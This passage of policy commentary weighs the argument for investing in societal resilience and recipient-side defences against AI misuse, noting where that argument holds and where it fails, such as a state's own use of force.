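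They would spend the effort on resilience, the capacity to absorb and limit harm. They also point out that a model often cannot distinguish good uses from bad. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, but the recipient's mail filter can examine the links and the sender's address. Defences at the recipient's end work whichever model was used, even an open-weight one. Governments can also fund defenders, help them use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, and require companies to report incidents.

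This argument is strong where harm has to pass through something that others can defend, such as a bank's payment system or a software company's code. It is weaker where an attacker could do enormous damage before any defence responded, and people disagree about how close AI has brought such attacks. It applies least to a state's own use of force. Filters and backups can protect an email account from a fraudster, but the people in a building that a government has wrongly chosen to bomb have no comparable defence, and their safety depends on somebody refusing to approve the strike.
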